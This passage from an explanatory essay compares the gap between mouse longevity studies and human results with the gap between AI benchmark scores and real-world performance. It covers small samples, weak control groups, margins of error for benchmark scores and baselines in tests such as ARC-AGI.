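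Laboratory mice also live unusually sheltered lives, with steady temperatures, few infections, little room to move and, in most studies, as much food as they want. A drug that weakens the immune system might do little harm in a clean cage but much more in a nursing home.

Many studies also use an inbred strain, in which the animals are almost genetically identical. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to GLP-1R-activating drug treatment slows ageing and extends lifespan*, Laura Sinclair of the University of Exeter explains that researchers limit genetic diversity on purpose, because it makes small effects easier to detect. The price is that a more varied population may respond differently. In this respect, a study of 80 inbred mice is a little like a study of 80 identical siblings. (The ITP avoids this problem by using genetically varied mice.)

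Drugs that work in mice have often failed in people. KFF Health News' *A ‘Fountain Of Youth’ Pill?* mentions several that worked against an Alzheimer's-like disease in mice but not in people. It also quotes Felipe Sierra, then head of aging biology at the US National Institute on Aging (NIA), on why he took none of the compounds that had done well in mice: "Because I'm not a mouse." That is a good reason not to take the compounds, but mouse results are still the best guide to which drugs deserve a human trial.

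### Calorie restriction in monkeys

Calorie restriction, which means eating less without becoming malnourished, lengthens life in most strains of laboratory rodents. Rhesus monkeys are a much closer comparison to people. They share about 93% of their genome sequence with humans, vary genetically about as much as humans do, and live for decades.

The two long monkey studies that had conflicting survival results took place at the NIA, with 121 monkeys, and at the University of Wisconsin, with 76. The two teams compared their data in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017). In Wisconsin, the control monkeys died at 1.87 times the rate of the calorie-restricted ones, with a confidence interval of 1.12 to 3.11. At the NIA, restriction made no significant difference to survival, whether it began early or late in life.

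The most likely explanation is that the two studies fed their control monkeys differently. The Wisconsin controls could eat as much as they wanted during the day, and they weighed about 18% more than the average for research monkeys in the United States. The NIA team gave its controls fixed portions to avoid overfeeding. Those that entered the study in old age weighed 10 to 15% less than the average, so the "unrestricted" animals were already eating rather little. The Wisconsin diet also had twice as much fat as the NIA diet, and sugar made up 45% of its carbohydrate, compared with less than 7% in the NIA diet.

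Age also mattered. The Wisconsin monkeys were adults of 7 to 15 when restriction began, but some of the NIA monkeys were a year old. Among the NIA animals that started young, the restricted ones reached 80% mortality before the controls did, which suggests that restriction may be risky for some juveniles. Separately, the NIA staff monitored endometriosis, a disease of the uterine lining, but did not treat it until 2010. It killed 12 of the 44 females in the younger groups, compared with two of 30 in Wisconsin, and made any effect of diet on female survival harder to see.

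So both studies may be right. The effect of eating less depends on how much, and what, the animal would have eaten otherwise. An overweight person who eats a lot of sugar resembles the Wisconsin controls and might benefit from cutting back, while a slim person who eats well resembles the NIA controls and might benefit little.

This account calls for caution because the researchers worked it out after seeing the results, and because the studies differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. Their argument from the NIA's old-age group is also weaker than it looks. Mattison and colleagues take the males' median survival of about 35 years, compared with about 26 for captive monkeys in general, as evidence that eating less helps. But a monkey that joins a study at 20 has already survived the years in which many others die, so such a group would have a high median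 survival on almost any diet.

The two studies' results were more consistent for disease than for survival. Control monkeys developed age-related conditions at 2.7 times the rate of restricted monkeys in Wisconsin and at 2.1 times the rate in the NIA's younger groups. Mattison and colleagues think it highly likely that people would benefit too. That seems reasonable for disease, although the biology may differ from that in rodents. *Will calorie restriction work in humans?* (Cava and Fontana, 2013) reports that many of the hormonal and metabolic changes typical of long-lived restricted rodents did not appear in either group of monkeys.

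### Aspirin: a large trial with a clear answer

Aspirin lengthened the lives of male mice in an early ITP test. *Glycine supplementation extends lifespan of male and female mice* describes a later test, which found no effect in either sex at two other doses. It was plausible that aspirin would keep people healthy for longer, since it reduces inflammation and blood clotting.

Longevity researchers rarely get to run a trial as large as Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly (ASPREE). Investigators randomly assigned 19,114 healthy people in Australia and the United States, nearly all aged 70 or over, to take 100 mg of aspirin or a placebo every day. The main outcome was disability-free survival, the time until a person died, developed dementia or became persistently disabled. McNeil, Tonkin and colleagues (2025) write in *From the ASPREE investigators* that they chose this outcome to count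 both aspirin's benefits and its harms. Deaths from bleeding would count against aspirin even if it prevented heart attacks.

The investigators stopped the treatment in June 2017, after a median of 4.7 years, because an analysis indicated that continuing would be futile. *Examining evidence of time-dependent treatment effects* reports a hazard ratio of 1.01 for the main result (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.11). A hazard ratio is the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group, so 1.01 means practically no difference. The rate of serious bleeding was 38% higher on aspirin. *THE ASPREE STUDY* (Murray, McNeil and Eldadah, 2019) also describes a surprising trend toward more deaths on aspirin, mainly from cancer.

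In *Effect of aspirin on healthspan in community-dwelling older adults*, Zheng, Phyo and colleagues (2026) studied the same participants using a measure closer to what longevity researchers mean by healthspan. They counted the time until a person first had cardiovascular disease, diabetes, dementia or cancer, or died. The hazard ratio was 0.98, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.05. They report that 5,835 people lost their healthspan during the trial, but 2,045 already had diabetes when they enrolled, which leaves 3,790 new cases. Excluding people with existing diabetes did not change the hazard ratio.

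These negative results are informative because the intervals exclude a reduction of more than about 8%, and TAME is testing for a 20% reduction. They apply most directly to this dose and this age group. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 100 mg may be too little to reduce inflammation and that age 70 may be too late to start. They found no extra benefit among the 11% of participants who had taken aspirin regularly before the trial. This is only weak evidence against the idea that 70 is too late, because those participants had chosen to take aspirin and may have had worse health to begin with.

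Aspirin's results in mice were inconsistent, so it is an imperfect example of mouse results failing to predict human ones. A better example would be a drug that works reliably in mice and has had a proper trial in people.

### Rapamycin: a trial of a different question

Rapamycin works reliably in mice, but it has not yet had such a trial in people. *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest placebo-controlled trial of rapamycin for healthy aging so far, the Participatory Evaluation of Aging with Rapamycin for Longevity (PEARL). AgelessRx, a company that offers longevity prescriptions online, ran the trial. Participants aged 50 to 85 took 5 mg of rapamycin, 10 mg or a placebo once a week for 48 weeks, and 114 finished.

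Rapamycin had no detectable effect on the main outcome, visceral fat, which is the fat around the internal organs. Women on the higher dose gained about 6 percentage points more lean tissue than women on placebo and reported less pain. But that group had only eight women, and the confidence interval for the gain in lean tissue ran from 0.9 to 11.5 points. Small groups often produce large differences by chance, and the team looked at many measures in men and women separately. The trial's small size is therefore more a reason for doubt than for confidence, although Moel and colleagues argue that seeing any benefit in such a small trial makes a real effect more likely.

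During the trial, the team also learned that its capsules, made by a specialist pharmacy, produced only about a third of the blood concentration that the standard commercial product did. The 10 mg dose was therefore equivalent to about 3.3 mg of the commercial product.

PEARL is weak evidence about whether the mouse results carry over to people. Mice in the ITP eat rapamycin in their food every day, and researchers record when they die. The people in PEARL took a small weekly dose for less than a year, and researchers measured their fat. They were also unusually health-conscious, so they had less room to improve. Citing PEARL as proof that rapamycin doesn't work in people is the same kind of mistake as citing its lean-tissue result as proof that it does. The trial is more useful on safety, because side effects were about equally common in all three groups, apart from more stomach trouble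 on rapamycin.

Other trials suggest that drugs of this type do affect at least one aspect of aging in people. According to *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, people aged 65 and over responded better to a flu vaccine after six weeks on low doses of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin. This is encouraging, but a stronger vaccine response does not show that the drug extends life.

### Semaglutide: when the human trials came first

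Reversing the usual order, researchers tested semaglutide, a treatment for diabetes and obesity, in large human trials, and doctors prescribed it widely, before anyone showed that it lengthened the lives of healthy old mice. In *Late-life semaglutide treatment slows ageing and extends lifespan in female mice*, Feng, Barthez and colleagues (2026) gave daily injections to 20-month-old females of a single inbred strain, 40 on semaglutide and 39 on saline. Median lifespan was 834 days with semaglutide and 742 days with saline, a gain of 12%. The proportional gain in remaining lifespan was much larger because treatment began so late. After the injections started, the median treated mouse lived for about 225 more days and the median control mouse for about 130.

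The drug also cut food intake by 24%, so the mice may have lived longer simply because they ate less. To examine this, the researchers gave ten mice semaglutide for five months and fed ten others the same reduced amount of food without the drug. Strength and endurance held up about equally well in both groups, but the semaglutide mice did better on spatial memory, exploration and blood sugar control. The comparison is imperfect because the diet matched only the amount of food, although NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* (2026) describes it as matching the treated animals' feeding pattern. The dieting mice ate their ration quickly and then fasted for many hours, while the semaglutide mice ate gradually through the day.

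More importantly, none of the mice in the lifespan experiment were on the diet, so it remains unclear whether semaglutide lengthens life more than an equal cut in food would, as *Late-Life GLP-1 Treatment Increases Lifespan in Female Mice* points out. The same article notes that a lifespan of 742 days is at the low end for females of this strain, so a repeat with longer-lived controls would be valuable. The monkey studies raise the question of how much of the benefit depends on controls that can eat all day in a small cage.

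In the drug's favor, deaths from several causes other than tumors seemed to come later in the treated mice, so the gain probably isn't only from slowing the cancers that kill most laboratory mice.

The study included no males. Sinclair calculates that the schedule corresponds to a woman starting semaglutide at about 62 and taking it for life, which many people would find difficult. The mice showed no ill effects, but people often complain of nausea.

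In the same set of comments from the Science Media Centre, Naveed Sattar of the University of Glasgow points out that large analyses of placebo-controlled trials already link drugs of this class to lower mortality in people with diabetes, and that a trial called SELECT offers supporting evidence in people without diabetes. However, SELECT enrolled people who were overweight and had heart disease. The mouse study raises the possibility that healthy old people of normal weight would benefit too, but there is little human evidence for that group. They have less to gain from eating less, and losing muscle may harm those who are frail.

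UC San Diego reports that semaglutide slowed aging, as measured by epigenetic clocks, in a 32-week randomized trial of 108 adults with HIV and excess abdominal fat. This is some evidence, but the clocks are a surrogate for aging-related outcomes, and the patients were an unusual group. Feng and colleagues themselves call for long-term trials in older people that measure those outcomes.

### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

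An AI system's test results have to carry over to its use by people, much as results in mice have to carry over to humans. Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomized trial with about 1,300 members of the public. Each participant read a doctor-written description of a medical problem, then had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, from looking after it at home to calling an ambulance. Some had a chatbot to help, and others used whatever methods they normally would.

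The models named a correct condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the complete descriptions directly. People using the same models named one in only 34% of cases, no better than people without a chatbot.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, divided this gap of 61 points into parts by changing one feature of the test at a time:

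| Who writes the query | Form of the exchange | Whose answer counts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Single question | The model's | 95% |
| Members of the public | Single question | The model's | 83% |
| Members of the public | Conversation | The model's | 64% |
| Members of the public | Conversation | The person's | 34% |

The first two steps, which account for 12 and 19 points, reflect gaps in the test. The benchmark used complete, expertly written queries, but real users leave things out or describe them badly. A benchmark that collected queries from the public and let the conversations continue could have revealed these 31 points without anyone studying what users decide.

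The last 30 points come from how people use the system. In these cases, the model gave a correct answer during the conversation, but the person didn't adopt it. Detecting this takes an experiment with people, because no test of the model alone can reveal it, however realistic the questions. The exact division deserves limited weight, because the size of each step can depend on the order in which researchers make the changes, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* warns that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

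That paper loosely matches the first kind of gap to construct validity and the second to external validity, but the match isn't very good. The original test may have been an excellent measure of diagnosis from complete information. Its score didn't carry over to diagnosis from incomplete information, which is also a failure of external validity.

The models were much less accurate about what to do than about the name of the condition, though what to do probably matters more to a patient. On their own they were right about it in 56% of cases, and people using them were right in 44%. The gap is only 12 points mainly because the models did badly to begin with. A developer who advertised the 95% score for naming the condition would have been hiding this weaker result from the same test.

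The trial has its own problem of external validity, since the participants were not ill. A sick person can feel the symptoms and has more at stake, so she might describe them better, or panic and describe them worse. Raman and colleagues present the last step as whether patients follow the model's advice, but the participants only had to name a condition. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions and state its conclusion more plainly, which could shrink both parts of the gap.

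Other medical studies show each kind of gap more or less separately. Hager and colleagues (2024), also discussed in the same paper, found that models did up to 15% worse on real hospital cases than on licensing exams. That gap comes mostly from the test. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers thought their notes were better when a model had helped, but they didn't get better at choosing which patients to test. Researchers seldom check for either problem. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies of medical language models used real patient data.

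### Software developers and their tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which people did their own work instead of acting out scenarios. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI tools.

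Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. The slowdown was surprising because models were doing well on coding benchmarks at the time. But those benchmarks usually accept any code that passes a set of automatic checks, while these developers also cared about style, documentation and whether the code fitted the rest of the project. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting its work.

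The slowdown therefore had at least two causes. The models' work often fell short of what the projects required, which a better test could have shown. The developers also misjudged how much the tools helped, so they kept using them when working without them would have been faster. The trial measured the combined effect and could not separate the causes as clearly as the chatbot study did.

The trial is evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experts working on large projects they knew extremely well. Many people cited it as evidence for the broader claim that AI slows programmers down. But a newcomer to a project has more to learn from an AI system, and someone starting a small program from scratch has fewer conventions to satisfy. METR warned that the result might not apply to other developers, other kinds of software or later models.

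METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers took part again, and this time they were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. These figures alone don't rule out the possibility that AI made no difference.

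METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. As the tools became more useful, recruiting became harder, and some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. Randomization still gave a fair comparison for the tasks in the study, but those tasks no longer represented the developers' ordinary work, so METR decided to change the design.

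### Freelance projects and the meaning of an early gap

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gets closer to actual work by testing AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's.

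In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, although models had very high scores on many other benchmarks. Those scores were a poor guide to whether AI could replace freelancers. But in November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21%.

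Agents did fail at nearly all of this work in 2025, as skeptics said, but any skeptic who concluded that they would keep failing at it was wrong within 13 months. Researchers can learn more about the gap between mice and people, but mice don't become more like people from one year to the next. AI models do change, so anyone who reports a gap between their test scores and their performance at real work should give the model and the date. The benchmark scores of 2025 greatly exaggerated what agents could do at the time, but they may have been useful as an early signal, because they were a better guide to what the next generation would do.

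Other gaps may close more slowly. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects, and those may be harder than the rest. The index also provides little evidence about gaps that come from how people use a system, because its agents work from a finished brief and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team. A client who can't explain what she wants, or who ignores good advice, would cause trouble even for a much better model. Better models may help by asking the right questions, but people's habits and the way they organize their work also have to change, and the index doesn't measure how quickly that happens.

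## Small samples and weak comparison groups

Whether a result carries over to other settings matters only if the result is real. If a study has few animals, or a test has few questions, chance can produce an apparent effect. An unsuitable comparison group can do the same even in a large study. Either problem can also hide a real effect. In one well-known case from longevity research, small samples made a promising intervention look dangerous.

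### Calorie restriction in dozens of mouse strains

Researchers have known for a century that calorie restriction can lengthen the lives of rodents, so two papers from 2010 came as a surprise. In both, some mouse strains lived longer on less food, but most showed no effect or died sooner. *Reducing the strain on calorie restriction* (Speakman and Mitchell, 2026) describes how both teams used a set of inbred strains from a breeding experiment on alcohol tolerance. Liao and colleagues restricted the diets of males and females from 41 strains. Among the males, 11 strains lived shorter lives and only two lived longer. Rikke and colleagues restricted the diets of females from 42 strains, 27 of which were also in Liao's study.

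If genes determine whether eating less helps or harms, some people who restrict their diets to live longer may be shortening their lives. The papers also seemed to offer a way to find those genes, by comparing the strains that lived longer on less food with the strains that died sooner. Other papers have cited Liao's study more than 400 times, but 15 years later nobody has found the genes.

An early sign of trouble was that the two laboratories got different results for the same strains. Strain 110 lived 440 days longer on restriction in Liao's laboratory and 200 days shorter in Rikke's. Across the strains both teams studied, responses in one laboratory did not correlate at all with responses in the other. Even within Liao's study, the responses of males and females of the same strain were only weakly similar.

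Liao's team generally had no more than five restricted and five unrestricted mice for each strain and sex. For two strains, the result rested on the lifespan of a single mouse. To see how much chance matters with such small groups, suppose that individual lifespans within a strain have a standard deviation of 200 days. The difference between the averages of two groups of n mice then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of:

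200 × √(1/n + 1/n)

With five mice in each group, the standard error of the difference in mean lifespan is about 126 days. If dietary restriction truly added 50 days in every strain, it would still appear to shorten life in about a third of them. With 30 mice in each group, the standard error falls to about 52 days, and restriction would appear to shorten life in about one strain in six.

Speakman and Mitchell used a simulation to check whether chance could explain the pattern in Liao's data:

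1. They pooled the lifespans of all the mice, ignoring strain, into four sets: unrestricted males, restricted males, unrestricted females and restricted females.
2. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each set and used these to define four bell-shaped distributions.
3. For each sex, they drew five unrestricted and five restricted lifespans at random and treated them as one imaginary strain. They did this 41 times.
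4. They removed some of the imaginary mice so that the group sizes matched those in the real study.
5. They calculated the average gain or loss for each imaginary strain.

Every imaginary strain drew its mice from the same distributions, so no strain had a response of its own. The simulated gains and losses still varied almost as widely as the real ones, and the relationship between males and females was nearly identical in both data sets. The real responses varied slightly more, but for males that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Speakman and Mitchell conclude that the apparent strain effects are largely sampling artifacts.

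That conclusion is mostly convincing, but the simulation somewhat overstates the effect of chance. It pools all the mice, which mixes the variation within each strain with the differences between long-lived and short-lived strains. Those differences largely cancelled out in the real study because Liao's team compared restricted mice with unrestricted mice of the same strain. The simulated groups therefore vary more than real groups would by chance alone, so genuine strain effects may explain more of the results than the close match suggests.

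Sampling error also can't explain why losses in lifespan outnumbered gains, since it raises results as often as it lowers them. The simulation took its averages from Liao's data, so it reproduced that pattern without explaining it. Something about the experiment may have harmed the restricted mice. They lived five to a cage, where hungry animals may fight over food, and many died before 600 days, which was rarer among the unrestricted mice. Liao's team argued against this explanation because they saw no open fighting, and when they housed four of the affected strains singly, restriction still shortened life in three. But Rikke's team had to remove some animals because of deaths from fighting, and both teams excluded mice that died within 100 days of starting the diet. Speakman and Mitchell have seen no deaths that early in their experiments with singly housed mice.

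The difference in strain 110 may also have causes other than chance. Assuming the same 200-day standard deviation, two estimates from groups of five would usually fall within about 350 days of each other, but the two estimates for this strain were 640 days apart. Chance differences are largest in the strains people pick as examples, but the laboratories also started the diet at different ages and used different feeding schedules.

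A larger experiment is better evidence than any simulation. Unnikrishnan and colleagues took the four strains whose lives dietary restriction had shortened most in Liao's study and repeated the test with at least 30 mice per group. They tested both sexes of each strain, and all eight comparisons should have shown harm if the original results were right. Restriction lengthened life in four, had no clear effect in three and shortened life in one. That decrease was much smaller than in the original study, and it occurred in males, which are more likely to fight.

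Some of this improvement was bound to happen. The four strains with the worst results were probably also unlucky, and bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so their next results would tend to be nearer the average. This effect, called regression to the mean, would have made the losses smaller even if restriction truly harmed these strains. But in that case restriction should still have shortened their lives on average, and half of the comparisons showed gains.

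Small studies can create false alarms as well as false hope. The 2010 papers on calorie restriction created a false alarm, and researchers spent years looking for the genes behind differences that were mostly noise. Anyone who rejected calorie restriction because of those papers made the same mistake as someone who buys a supplement because of one small trial. An older and much larger study, of more than 60,000 singly housed rodents, had found that restriction lengthened life in every strain tested (four of mice and three of rats), though by different amounts.

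### Short-lived controls and the 900-day rule

Regression to the mean can also make a treatment look good. Let μ be the true average lifespan of untreated mice in a colony, and let d be the true gain from a drug. Each group's average also contains a chance error, e₁ for the controls and e₂ for the treated mice. The apparent gain is:

(μ + d + e₂) − (μ + e₁) = d + e₂ − e₁

If the controls happen to die early, the drug looks better than it is. When chance shortens the controls' average lifespan by 50 days, a useless drug will appear, on average, to add 50 days. Controls that happen to live unusually long make the drug look worse and can hide a real benefit.

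Control mice may also die early because of poor food, infection or an inherited disease. A drug that relieves one of these problems will lengthen life in such mice but may do nothing for healthy ones. Using more mice reduces chance error, but the study still measures only the drug's effect in sick mice.

The lifespan of untreated mice of the same strain varies widely between laboratories. Spiridonova, Kriukov and colleagues (2024), in *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies*, reviewed studies of males from the most widely used inbred strain and found that the median lifespan of the controls ranged from 600 to 980 days. Successful treatments typically extend lifespan by no more than 15%. In most of the well-known experiments they examined, the treated mice outlived their own controls but lived no longer than the longest-lived controls in another study. Rapamycin was a notable exception.

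Gene studies have the same weakness. *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice Using Demographic Measurements* (de Magalhães, Thompson et al., 2018) examined 30 genetic changes that had lengthened life in mice. In one experiment, females without the gene *Slc13a1* had a median lifespan of 2.06 years, 23% longer than the 1.68 years for normal females, but normal mice in several of the other experiments lived for more than 2.5 years. The paper also estimated how quickly the risk of death rose with age, and found that only two of the 30 changes slowed that rise. Most of the others seem to have reduced deaths without slowing aging, although such estimates are uncertain when a study has only a few dozen mice.

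Pabis, Barardo and colleagues, in *The impact of short-lived controls on the interpretation of lifespan experiments*, proposed a simple remedy that they call the 900-day rule. They estimate that healthy mice of the common laboratory strains can reach a median lifespan of about 900 days. Unless other laboratories have repeated the result, they would place high confidence in a treatment only if it passes one of two tests:

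- The controls had a median lifespan of 900 days, give or take 50, and the treated mice lived significantly longer.
- The treated mice had a median lifespan well above 900 days, for which Pabis and colleagues use a cutoff of 950.

The semaglutide experiment described earlier fails both tests, with median lifespans of 742 days for the controls and 834 for the treated mice. Semaglutide may still have slowed aging, but the experiment can't distinguish that from relief of some problem that was shortening the lives of those particular mice.

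To support the rule, Pabis and colleagues looked at whether treatments work better when the controls are short-lived. In ITP data on 68 drugs, longer control lifespans went with smaller gains (a correlation of −0.27 across 395 combinations of drug, sex and test site). But the algebra above shows that chance alone would produce such a pattern, because e₁ raises the controls' lifespan and lowers the apparent gain by the same amount.

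The team therefore measured how much of the pattern chance would produce. For each experiment, they drew two groups at random from the control mice and labeled one "treated". Neither group had received a drug, so any relationship between control lifespan and apparent gain had to be spurious. In the ITP data, this spurious relationship was almost as steep as the one found with the mice that were actually treated, and Pabis and colleagues conclude that regression to the mean explains the pattern. The ITP results are therefore not good evidence that drugs work better in shorter-lived groups of mice.

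In the calorie-restriction studies, by contrast, females from long-lived strains responded worse to restriction than chance would predict, and males showed a similar but uncertain trend. Pabis and colleagues drew their random groups within each strain, which avoids the pooling problem in Speakman and Mitchell's simulation. Their analysis suggests that the strain studies contained some real differences along with a lot of noise.

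The rule is useful for judging a single small study, since the reader usually can't tell whether the controls were unlucky, unhealthy or neither. It sorts some well-known treatments sensibly, since 16 of 30 rapamycin studies passed but only one of 20 metformin studies did. But it can reject drugs that work. When Pabis and colleagues pooled the ITP's three sites, only rapamycin, alone or in combination, passed consistently, and only in females, although several other drugs have significantly lengthened life in the program. The ITP's male controls have a median lifespan of about 800 days, so a drug must add roughly 150 days to pass in males. If the groups are large and the animals well cared for, a significant gain of 80 days is more credible than the rule implies.

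A treatment that only restores a normal lifespan may be worth having. Pabis and colleagues point out that many people age in conditions that are far from ideal. A drug that helps mice with poor diets might help people with poor diets, even if it has no effect on aging.

### Error bars for benchmark scores

A benchmark score has a sampling error too, because the questions are a sample of all the questions the test could have contained. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p. A single answer, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is:

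√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate on questions of that kind. For a model that scores 80% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points. With 500 questions, the margin is about ±3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

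A five-point lead on a 30-question test is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Few benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates when they compare models, so readers often have to work out the margin of error themselves. That margin covers only chance in which questions were chosen, not a mismatch between the test and real work.

Running a test several times reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from using a small set of questions. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Two models might each average 80% on a 30-question test. The first always solves the same 24 questions and fails the other six. Ten runs all give the same score, and the margin of error stays at ±14 points because the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 30 questions. The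 second has an 80% chance of solving any question, so ten runs work like 300 separate questions and reduce the margin to about ±4.5 points.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In general, the variance of a score averaged over k runs is:

(B + W/k)/n

The uncertainty in a model's score comes from variance between questions in how likely the model is to solve them, and from variance between attempts at the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the second source. A developer who runs 30 questions ten times each and calculates the margin of error as if there were 300 questions may make the result look far more certain than it is.

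Related questions create a similar problem. If a reading test has 500 questions about 50 passages, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all ten of its questions wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large. The margin of error for a score of 80% grows from ±3.5 points to ±6.7, as if the test had only 135 independent questions. The calorie-restriction studies had the same weakness, because with about five mice per group and five per cage, one fight or infection could affect every treated animal of a strain.

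Paired comparisons, in contrast, can make a small test more informative. Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 80% on the same 500 questions. If an analyst treats the scores as independent, the difference is 2 points with a margin of ±4.9, which looks like nothing. But both models probably found the same questions easy and the same ones hard. Suppose they gave equally good answers to 480 questions, only A was right on 15, and only B was right on five. Let b and c be the shares of questions that only A and only B answered correctly. The standard error of the difference is then:

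√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

With b = 0.03 and c = 0.01, the margin is about ±1.7 points, so the 2-point lead is probably real. It would be a mistake to dismiss it because the two models' error bars overlap. Mouse researchers can't make the same comparison directly because, as Speakman and Mitchell put it, "you cannot kill the same mouse twice". The nearest substitute is to put genetically near-identical mice from an inbred strain on different diets.

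### Weak baselines in AI tests

Short-lived controls have a close parallel in AI research. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Qwen's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The margin of error with 500 problems is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gain.

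The unedited model was a poor comparison, however. The researchers ran it in its long-form "thinking" mode, where it got stuck repeating itself until it reached the length limit on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, which is the developer's default, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% in an independent re-run. The edit had mostly fixed a fault that users could avoid by keeping the default. When GPT-6 Astra edited a different small model that rarely got stuck, the score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. It is still impressive that one AI system could find and repair a fault by directly changing another's weights, but the experiment is poor evidence that it can make small models much better at mathematics.

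Some tests have no untreated group. For an AI agent, the simplest equivalent is a program that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks on one benchmark. An agent that scores 50% on those tasks is only 12 points better than a program that does nothing. A benchmark designer can measure this baseline in an afternoon and publish it next to the other scores.

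Two models may also face different conditions during a test. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play a customer, and Caban reports that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played that role. If two developers use different simulated customers, a 5-point gap between their agents may come entirely from the simulated customers.

### Who counts as the human baseline

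People often compare AI systems with "humans", which can mean a typical person, an expert or the best result from a group. The difference matters in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around them, two people tested the private tasks in the first version. They scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks is true only of their combined results.

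The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has a weaker baseline of the same kind. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. "Humans solve 100%" is therefore a result of how the designers chose the tasks, and is weak evidence of how an individual would score. If ten people each had a 30% chance of solving a task, there would be an 85% chance that at least two of them solved it and the task qualified. A model that scored 60% on such tasks would look far worse than "humans", even though its score was twice that of the average person who tried them.

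This baseline suits its original purpose of showing that the puzzles don't require special training, but it is a poor standard for claims that AI is still below human level. The opposite mistake is to treat a win over ordinary volunteers as a win over experts. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmarks, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels in the third version. That is good evidence that the model learns these games more efficiently than a typical newcomer, but it doesn't establish that the model is more efficient than the best human players.

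### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 places an AI agent in a series of small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to work out both by exploring, and then reach the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard test setup.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted setup preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. Three models have scores on both:

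| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Memory makes a large difference to scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort. The adapted runs were also cheaper. ARC Prize paid about $19,000 for the one that scored 99.9% and about $26,000 for the standard run at maximum effort.

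Comparing scores from the two setups is misleading. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives the 99.9% figure in its introduction. News coverage, including TNW's, compared it with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard setup. A mouse study would have the same flaw if the treated animals lived in better cages than the controls.

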